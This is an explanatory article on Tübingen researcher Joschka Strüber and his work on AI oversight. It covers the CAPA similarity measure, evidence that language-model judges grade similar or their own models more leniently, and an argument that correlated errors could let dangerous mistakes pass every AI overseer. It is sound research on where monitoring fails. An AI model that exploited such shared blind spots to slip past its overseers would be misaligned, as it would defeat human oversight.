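# Joschka Strüber: career and research on language models

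## Who is Joschka Strüber?

Joschka Strüber is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. He is a member of Matthias Bethge's group at the Tübingen AI Center and works on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He mainly studies how well one language model can check the work of another, and how a model can learn to ask for information it lacks.

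Strüber led the experiments on judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), which found that language models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. He is the second of its nine authors. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026), on which he is one of three equal first authors, trained small models to ask better questions by rewarding them for each question that brought them closer to the answer.

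### Education and doctorate

On his homepage, Strüber lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from the University of Münster, then a second master's, in machine learning, from Tübingen, and then the doctorate in Bethge's group. He gives no dates or thesis titles.

Judging by his publications, Strüber most likely did his second master's and started his doctorate between July 2021 and 2025. His first paper is Berns, Strueber and Beecks (2021), *Local Gaussian Process Model Inference Classification for Time Series Data* ("Strueber" avoids the umlaut). The University of Münster's entry for it, dated July 2021, lists all three authors in Christian Beecks's group for practical computer science. By 2025 Strüber was publishing from Tübingen. Whether the 2021 paper grew out of a thesis is unknown.

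The Tübingen AI Center is a joint centre of the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Bethge directs it and holds the university's professorship for computational neuroscience and machine learning, according to Bethgelab's *Language Model Agents*. Strüber also thanks the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems for support in both of his main papers, but does not say what form the support took. The school is an interdisciplinary doctoral programme that the Max Planck Institute runs with the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, according to IMPRS-IS's *IMPRS is now accepting applications for 2026*.

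In early 2026, Strüber still described himself as a PhD student and marked the paper on asking questions as "coming soon" in his publication list. The bibliographic index page *Joschka Strüber*, which already includes that paper, also lists Tübingen as his current affiliation and Münster as a former one.

### The 2021 paper on time series

A time series is a list of measurements in chronological order, such as the trace of a heartbeat, the hourly readings of an electricity meter, or the vibrations of a machine. Classifying one means assigning it to a category, for example normal or abnormal heartbeats. The hard part is finding features that distinguish the categories, because two heartbeats of the same type can differ at almost every point and still have the same shape.

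Berns and colleagues looked for such features with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, with the property that the values at any finite set of times follow a joint normal distribution. Two functions fix it:

$$f(t) \sim \mathcal{GP}\big(m(t),\, k(t,t')\big)$$

Here $m(t)$ is the average value at time $t$, and the covariance function $k(t,t')$ measures how much the values at times $t$ and $t'$ vary together. If $k$ is high only for times close to each other, the curves are smooth but otherwise unconstrained. If it rises again at every multiple of 24 hours, they follow a daily cycle. A well-chosen covariance function compactly describes how a series behaves, and "model inference" in the paper's title means using an algorithm to find a suitable one from the data.

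This search takes a lot of computation. The work needed to judge how well a Gaussian process fits, using the standard calculation, grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a series twice as long takes about eight times the work. A single model for the whole series can also miss what happens in one part of it. Local methods ease both problems by cutting the data into segments and fitting a separate model to each.

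The method, called LOGIC, has three steps. It first uses Gaussian processes to approximate the hidden characteristics of each class of series. It then combines those characteristics into a feature representation, a set of numbers that stands in for the raw measurements, and finally passes these numbers to an ordinary classifier. Berns and colleagues deliberately left the choice of classifier open, so that a user can use whichever works best without changing the first two steps. In their own test they chose a fully connected neural network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and found that LOGIC could compete with the state of the art.

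That is a claim of parity, a fair result for a five-page short paper whose main idea is the interchangeable last step. Berns, Hüwel and Beecks continued the work without Strüber, presenting *LOGIC* at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining later in 2021.

### Collaborators in Tübingen and beyond

Nearly everyone who has written with Strüber since then works in one of a few closely linked institutes in Tübingen. Four of them, Bethge, Ilze Amanda Auzina, Ameya Prabhu and Shashwat Goel, co-wrote all of his papers from there. Prabhu, like Strüber, is affiliated with both the Tübingen AI Center and the university. Auzina began a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam in October 2021, after a year as a data scientist at IBM, and moved to Bethge's group in January 2025. Auzina led the statistical analysis for the paper on judges and, a year later, the reinforcement learning and the writing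 for the paper on asking questions.

Goel, the first author of the paper on judges, has been a doctoral student since 2024 at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network for AI research, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to Goel's *Curriculum Vitae*. The advisers are Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group at both institutes, and Douwe Kiela, chief executive of the company Contextual AI, according to AIhub's *Shashwat Goel*. Before that, Goel studied under Ponnurangam Kumaraguru at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and wrote a thesis on machine unlearning, the problem of making a trained model forget part of what it learned.

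Goel's background explains why most of the co-authors from outside Tübingen are on the 2025 paper. They include Kiela, Kumaraguru and Karuna Chandra, who is also from Hyderabad. Goel and colleagues list five of the nine authors as core contributors: Goel, Strüber, Auzina, Chandra and Prabhu. Goel conceived the project, and Geiping advised on the design of all the experiments.

Sergio Hernández-Gutiérrez joined for the 2026 paper as the third of its equal first authors and led the reward design. In *Sergio Gutiérrez*, Hernández-Gutiérrez describes a doctoral project at Tübingen on agents that discover how an environment works by interacting with it, with scientific discovery as the distant goal. Goel, Prabhu and Bethge shared supervision of the 2026 paper equally. Geiping is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgments, along with Susanne Keller, for help with "early directions".

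### Publications

Those early directions probably include *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, a workshop paper from the summer of 2025. Strüber and Auzina were joint first authors, and Goel, Keller, Geiping, Prabhu and Bethge were co-authors. The paper is on Strüber's own list but missing from the outside indexes, so their counts of his papers are one short.

In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals. Two of the largest are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which also have workshops where researchers often present work at an earlier stage. ML Anthology's *Strüber, Joschka* lists versions of the paper on judges from both an ICLR 2025 workshop and ICML 2025, with the same nine authors. At ICML it was a spotlight poster, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. The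 paper on asking questions began as a preprint dated 16 February 2026 and is now in the ICML 2026 programme.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Strüber's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Local Gaussian Process Model Inference Classification for Time Series Data* | International Conference on Scientific and Statistical Database Management, Tampa, Florida; short paper, pages 209–213 | Second of three |
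| 2025 | *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | ICLR 2025 workshop; then ICML 2025, spotlight poster (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, volume 267, pages 19621–19678) | Second of nine |
| 2025 | *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* | ICML 2025 Workshop on Assessing World Models, oral presentation | Joint first of seven |
| 2026 | *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* | Preprint; then ICML 2026, poster | Joint first of six |

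Goel and colleagues released a Python package, lm-sim, with the 2025 paper. It includes their own measure of how similar two models are and several older ones. Strüber published an online demonstration for the paper under the lab's name, as his Hugging Face profile page, *Joschka Strüber*, shows.

### Research interests and the concepts behind them

Strüber groups his publications so far under three subjects: scalable oversight of language models, post-training by reinforcement learning with dense, intrinsic rewards, and information seeking in long interactions. The time-series paper doesn't fit any of them.

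A language model cuts text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Both of Strüber's main papers rely on the probabilities that language models give to answers, as well as on the text the models generate. In the first, Strüber and coauthors compare the probabilities that two models give to the options of a multiple-choice question. In the second, they track the probability that a model gives to the right answer over a conversation.

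A model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, when developers train it to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Any later training is called post-training. One form is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that the model learns to produce similar text.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely, without needing answers for it to copy. In a game of twenty questions, a sparse reward comes only once, when the model names the secret word or runs out of turns, so it doesn't separate useful questions from wasted ones. A dense reward comes after every turn. Strüber calls this reward "intrinsic" because it comes from the model's own probabilities,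 with no second model to grade each step.

Beyond the subjects of his papers, Strüber names an interest in anything to do with post-training, as well as in reasoning models, latent reasoning, decoding strategies and world models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. In latent reasoning, those steps stay in the model's internal numbers. Decoding strategies are rules for turning a model's probabilities into text, such as always taking the most probable token or drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment behaves that lets a system predict the effects of an action. None of his papers has yet focused mainly on latent reasoning or decoding. His work has come closer to world models, judging by the workshop that accepted *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*.

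Oversight starts with measuring what a model can do. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the model's accuracy, the share of tasks it got right. The experiments that Strüber led used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems from 14 fields. A computer can score multiple-choice answers by matching them to the correct ones. Free text is harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive.

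Researchers therefore often have another large language model (LLM) do the reading, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Popular leaderboards such as Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval 2.0 rank models this way. Language models can also write the labels or preferences used to train other models, which people used to do. Goel and colleagues call these two uses "AI oversight".

Goel and colleagues adapted the term "AI oversight" from "scalable oversight", the older name that Strüber uses on his homepage. Scalable oversight is research on how people can keep supervising AI systems as they become harder to supervise, with a human still part of the process. In AI oversight, as Goel and colleagues define it, language models do the grading and labelling themselves. One reason to use models for this is cost, and the other is that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve.

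## Do AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do?

The judge experiments that Strüber led in the 2025 paper depend on a similarity measure called CAPA. Goel proposed CAPA and Auzina worked out its mathematical properties, according to the contribution note by Goel and colleagues.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. But the correction is imperfect, and some later studies with tighter controls found a smaller bias or none.

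Researchers already knew that language models favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. Leaderboards try to avoid this problem by leaving the judge out of the ranking, but this only works if the judge treats all other models alike, which Goel and colleagues doubted. They took the term "affinity bias" from research on human recruiters, who tend to prefer applicants with skills like their own.

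### From error consistency to CAPA

The simplest way to compare two models is to count the questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Accurate models do well on this count by chance alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions, while two that are right half the time will match on only 50%. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

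$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of matches, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share of matches expected from unrelated models with those accuracies. The result is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest excess possible.

This formula has two faults when applied to language models answering multiple-choice questions. It counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong options, because both are wrong. It also ignores the probability each model assigns to its answer. It treats a model that gives two options 51% and 49% as identical to one that gives the first option 99%, and as the opposite of one that gives them 49% and 51%.

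CAPA repairs both faults by redefining the two quantities. Observed agreement becomes

$$S=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i}p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

For each question $x$ in the set $D$, this multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option $o_i$ and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Chance agreement becomes

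$$E=\bar p_1\bar p_2+w\,(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The factor $w$ is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the number of wrong options. The first term covers the case where both are right, and the second the case where both pick the same wrong option, assuming that errors spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then has the same outer form as error consistency:

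$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{S-E}{1-E}$$

A CAPA value of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would. CAPA equals error consistency when there are only two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B:

| Question | Correct option | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) | Chance of the same answer |
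|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is the average of the last column, 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21. Error consistency is 1.00 because both models give A the highest probability both times, so they are right and wrong on the same questions.

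One drawback is that CAPA depends on confidence as well as overlap. The formula gives only 0.49 when Model 1 is compared with an exact copy of itself. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA always stays below 1, and they consider this harmless because the value approaches 1 as models become surer of the right answers. It could still matter when some models are much more confident than others. The assumption about wrong options is also a simplification, because a tempting wrong option that most models choose makes them all look alike. This form of CAPA also needs a fixed list of options, and Goel and colleagues leave a similar measure for free text to future work.

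### The judge experiment

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions. A Qwen model filtered out those that can't be answered without their options, leaving 8,707. The experiment covered 39 models from six families, with 135 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every question in two ways.

In the multiple-choice version, models saw the options and answered without writing out any reasoning. These results came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and include the probability each model gave to each option. The accuracies and CAPA values both come from these results. In the free-text version, models saw no options and reasoned step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

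Nine models then graded the free-text answers. Each judge saw the question and the answer but not the options. It also had no reference answer, as on leaderboards such as Arena-Hard-Auto. It replied with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the share of 1s is the graded model's Judgment score. No judge graded its own answers, which left 343 pairs of judge and model.

Judgment scores rose with CAPA for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. This correlation alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because a capable judge shares more answers with capable models, which deserve high marks. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for multiple-choice accuracy in two ways. They used a partial correlation, which removes the part of CAPA and the Judgment score that accuracy predicts and then correlates what is left. They also used a multiple regression, which predicts the Judgment score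 from CAPA and accuracy together, with a separate coefficient for each.

| Judge | Partial correlation | Coefficient of CAPA | Coefficient of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
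| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. If two models are equally accurate but one has a CAPA 0.1 higher with the judge, the regression predicts that Qwen2.5-72B will score the more similar one about 5 percentage points higher, and that Llama-3.1-8B will score it more than 11 points higher.

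The effect is generally stronger in small judges. The partial correlation is at least 0.60 for all four judges under 10 billion parameters and at most 0.45 for the four largest. Accuracy affects the large judges' scores more, probably because they are better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

All these results are statistically significant, but the tests assume that the models are independent, which they are not. Fourteen of the 39 belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and many models appear in two versions. The nine judges also graded the same answers, so their results are not independent either. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the tests show. This matters most for Llama-3.3-70B, whose partial correlation already has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

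### Is similarity the cause?

In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on the multiple-choice test, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The accuracies in this comparison come from multiple-choice questions answered directly, while the judge evaluated free-text answers written after chain-of-thought reasoning. The paper's appendix reports that the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 (those with extra training to follow instructions) did unusually well in free text. Part of the small Qwen model's lead may therefore come from better answers.

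The regressions have the same weakness. Five of the nine judges are Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 models. If other models in those families resemble them and also write better answers than their multiple-choice scores suggest, the estimated effect of similarity will partly reflect skill. Confidence may add to the error, because Goel and colleagues found instruction-tuned models overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, and confidence tends to raise CAPA.

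Another check in the appendix supports the original reading. Five strong judges regraded the free-text answers, this time seeing all the options with the correct one marked, and the majority decided each grade. Compared with these grades, most of the original judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted too many wrong answers, an error that skill in free text can't explain.

It is less clear which models benefited from the leniency. Llama-3.1-8B was lenient towards all models, while Qwen2.5-72B caught the mistakes of weak models but missed those of strong ones. Goel and colleagues interpret this as affinity bias, since strong models are also more similar to Qwen2.5-72B, but strong models' wrong answers may instead be more convincing. The regressions would have been a fairer test if they had used the five judges' verdicts instead of multiple-choice accuracy, although all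 five were also among the nine judges under study.

A cleaner design would compare the marks that different judges give to the same model, so that the model's skill in free text is the same in every comparison. Even that would not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Goel and colleagues point out that proof would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, and nobody yet had a good way to do so.

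### Shared mistakes or familiar text

Similarity between a judge and the model it grades could raise that model's score in at least two ways. A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training, so it will accept a mistake it would also make. It might also give higher scores to text that resembles its own, whether or not the content is right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of shared mistakes from that of writing style by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge was mistaken. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though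 in practice a judge reads an answer before marking it and may notice an error it would have made itself.

Judges also seem to favour familiar text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own answers. The study used the cleaner design, comparing how much support the same family received from different judges. Every family received more support from the judge in its own family, with the difference ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts on answer quality to the analysis barely changed the effect.

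Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause, since good text might also be easier for a judge to predict. But most of the questions had no single right answer, so shared factual mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

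Other results on model families are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controlled for quality, GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, reports a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

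### How much of self-preference is bias?

Most research since 2025 has examined the narrower question of whether judges favour their own answers. Part of this preference is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, code and factual questions, which have checkable answers. On mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict made such errors less common.

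Even those errors may have little to do with authorship, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to grade it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They applied the test to four earlier experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had used other models' verdicts as a standard of quality. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

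Some judges still showed a clear bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers over those of other models by 19 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was close to zero.

This result is evidence against the idea that judges recognise and reward their own answers, but it is weaker evidence against affinity bias. If the replacement answer contains the same mistake as the judge's own, the test subtracts the effect that Goel and colleagues wanted to measure. Roytburg and colleagues did get consistent results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer. Poor grading on hard questions could also produce the pattern in Strüber's experiment, because a model that fails on the same questions as the judge makes its mistakes where the judge is least able to catch them. CAPA can't distinguish this from a judge accepting a particular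 wrong answer because it would give that answer itself.

### Newer judges

The judges in the 2025 experiment were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, far behind the best models of late 2026. Tests of newer models have given conflicting results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve judges on an instruction-following benchmark and measured harmful self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.66, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.35. For most of the other judges, the interval included 1.

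*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested AI judges on medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so most of it did not come from seeing the names.

Two other studies found no notable bias in judges towards their own companies. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro graded about 450 transcripts of model behaviour. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the rest, but the GPT and Gemini judges also rated Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether models play down their makers' controversies, tested judges from seven companies for partiality to their own company and found no significant effect for any of them.

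Both studies tested whether judges favour their own company's models, which is different from favouring models similar to themselves. Because they compared judges from different companies, they would miss a bias that all the judges share. Such a bias is plausible, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

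## What do shared mistakes mean for using AI to oversee AI?

The 2025 paper links shared mistakes to two more problems for AI oversight. A model gains less from training on another model's labels when the two already make similar mistakes, and models' mistakes become more similar as their accuracy rises. Goel led the training experiments, and Chandra analysed the trend towards similar mistakes. Strüber helped write the paper but led neither part.

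Later studies, some on models from 2026, confirm that language models share many of their errors. The evidence on training is weaker than it first looks, and the claim that shared errors lead to failures no overseer catches is still an extrapolation.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

People may one day have to train models that are better than they are at the task. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by having a small model label the training data for a larger one. The larger model often outperformed the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

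Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, which makes 12 pairs. They used 15 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, each with two possible answers. For each pair and task, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned the weak model on correct answers to half of the training questions. This produced the weak supervisor.
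2. The supervisor labelled the other half, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned the strong model, the student, on those labels. The training formula also gave some weight to the student's own predictions.
4. They measured the gain, meaning the student's accuracy after this training minus its accuracy before.

The student's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the supervisor's 79.2%. It gained more on tasks where it had been less similar to the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student can learn from the supervisor's labels where the supervisor is right and the student is wrong.

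A simpler explanation is that the supervisor was further ahead on those tasks. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models shrinks the correlation to −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Goel and colleagues report this correlation as statistically significant. But similarity hardly varied between model pairs on the same task, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent observations, which is too few for a correlation of −0.35 to be significant.

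The result also applies only to supervisors that start out more accurate than the student. Goel and colleagues dropped three other weak models because they were less accurate than the student on some tasks and made the student worse.

Students can also beat their teachers for reasons that have little to do with what each model knows. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved this for simple mathematical models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For example, a student that fits its teacher's labels less closely can avoid copying some of their noise.

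### How much did the supervisor pass on?

Burns and colleagues had attributed the gains to elicitation, meaning that the student already has the ability and the labels only bring it out. To separate this effect from that of complementary knowledge, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct answers. They then sorted the test questions by whether this "elicited" model and the weak supervisor each got them right. The shares in the table are calculated from the average accuracies in the paper.

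| Elicited model | Weak supervisor | Share of test questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 76% | 97% |
| Right | Wrong | about 10% | 71.9% |
| Wrong | Right | about 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 11% | 12% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong on those questions, and the 42.2% to complementary knowledge, because the elicited model was wrong on that set.

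The 42.2% should be compared with how often the student would have corrected the elicited model's mistakes without the supervisor's help. That rate is below the 50% a coin toss would give, because the student starts from the same strong model as the elicited one and usually gives the same answers. Goel and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of predictions anyway, which is close to the 12% in the last row. On that reading, about 30 of the 42 points come from the supervisor.

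That baseline is probably too low. If two training runs are equally accurate, half of the predictions that change between them must go from wrong to right. The elicited model is wrong on about 14% of questions. If the 11% figure holds for the strong models, a second training run on correct answers would fix its mistakes on about 5.5% of all questions, which is about 40% of its mistakes, without a weak supervisor.

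Still, the student fixed far more mistakes where the supervisor was right than where it was wrong. Complementary knowledge could explain this, but it could also happen because those questions were easier. Training a second elicited model on the other half of the data and scoring it on the same four groups would help distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing the supervisors doesn't settle it either. Phi-2 was the only supervisor with no student from its own model family. The rate, 42.2% overall, was highest with Phi-2 for all three students and reached 50.2% for one of them. But the students also copied more of Phi-2's mistakes, so they may simply have followed it more closely. In any case, this could affect accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points (42.2% of 3% of the questions).

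Goel and colleagues also estimate the most the student could gain. Their lower estimate is 11.2 points, the gap between the student's starting accuracy and the elicited model's accuracy. Counting every question that either the elicited model or the supervisor gets right raises the estimate to 14.1 points, but to gain that much, the student would have to follow whichever is right whenever they disagree. The higher estimate also includes lucky guesses. If two models guessed at random on two-option questions, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

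*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of the gap between such a ceiling and the result of a majority vote. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Models can also disagree for reasons other than knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched the answers of 24 models for patterns that their overall skill did not explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

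### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Chandra analysed 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using their stored answers to MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Chandra sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in the same band from other developers. Leaving out models from the same developer matters because companies often build one model from another. On both benchmarks, average CAPA rose with accuracy.

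The team tested several possible explanations for the rise in similarity. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, and slightly higher on the hardest, so difficulty explains little. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Overconfidence, which tends to raise CAPA, can't be the whole cause, because a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities also rose. A measure that compares the models' full probability distributions stayed flat, but it doesn't adjust for accuracy.

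The last check was on architecture. Nearly all the models were transformers, the standard design for language models. Mamba is a different design that reads text by updating a memory of fixed size. Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model and a transformer from the same family, Falcon3, with two transformers from other companies:

| Falcon3 version | Compared with | CAPA of the Mamba model | CAPA of the transformer |
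|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Base | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instruction-tuned | Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The Mamba model was less similar to the outside models every time. Goel and colleagues still conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to increase diversity, and they suspect that training data matters more. One model family is too little evidence to decide either way.

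### What later studies found

Kim and colleagues, working at the same time, found the same trend with a simpler method. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. For 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even after the study controlled for company and, where known, architecture. The Hugging Face result partly overlaps with the 2025 paper's evidence because both use the same leaderboard, but the HELM result is a separate test.

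Random choice is a poor baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. As models improve, they stop choosing the implausible options, and their remaining mistakes are on plausible ones or on questions with a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, and flaws in the test explained some of this agreement. But 160 questions out of more than 12,000 are too few to explain the trend among models that missed thousands.

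In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the answers of 36 other models to estimate, for each pair of models, how tempting each question's wrong answers are to models in general. After correcting for this, they found that pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected across ten benchmarks. This shows that tempting options are not the only cause of shared errors, though they did not test whether the excess grows with accuracy.

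Models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 when extreme cases were given less weight. Faulty reference answers were not the main reason for this correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The study compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research.

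Among newer models, Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two answers. On the benchmark RewardBench they were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, against 0.20 for five small open models. By the usual formula, three judges with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones:

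$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56}\approx 1.4$$

Some of this overlap may come from faulty labels. When three judges that are nearly always right all disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

Inaccurate models can also overlap closely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks within a group of models that did badly, and 0.84 after controlling for differences between questions.

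### From shared mistakes to failures nobody catches

Goel and colleagues worry that people will depend more on AI oversight just as the overseeing models become less independent. Only the first two of the five steps in their argument are based on measurements.

| Step | Support in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| More accurate models make more similar mistakes | Measured on multiple-choice questions |
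| Judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves | Measured, as a correlation |
| As models improve, judges become more biased and AI labels less useful for training | Extrapolated |
| People hand over more of the checking because mistakes become harder for them to find | Assumed |
| Some dangerous mistakes get past every overseer | Extrapolated |

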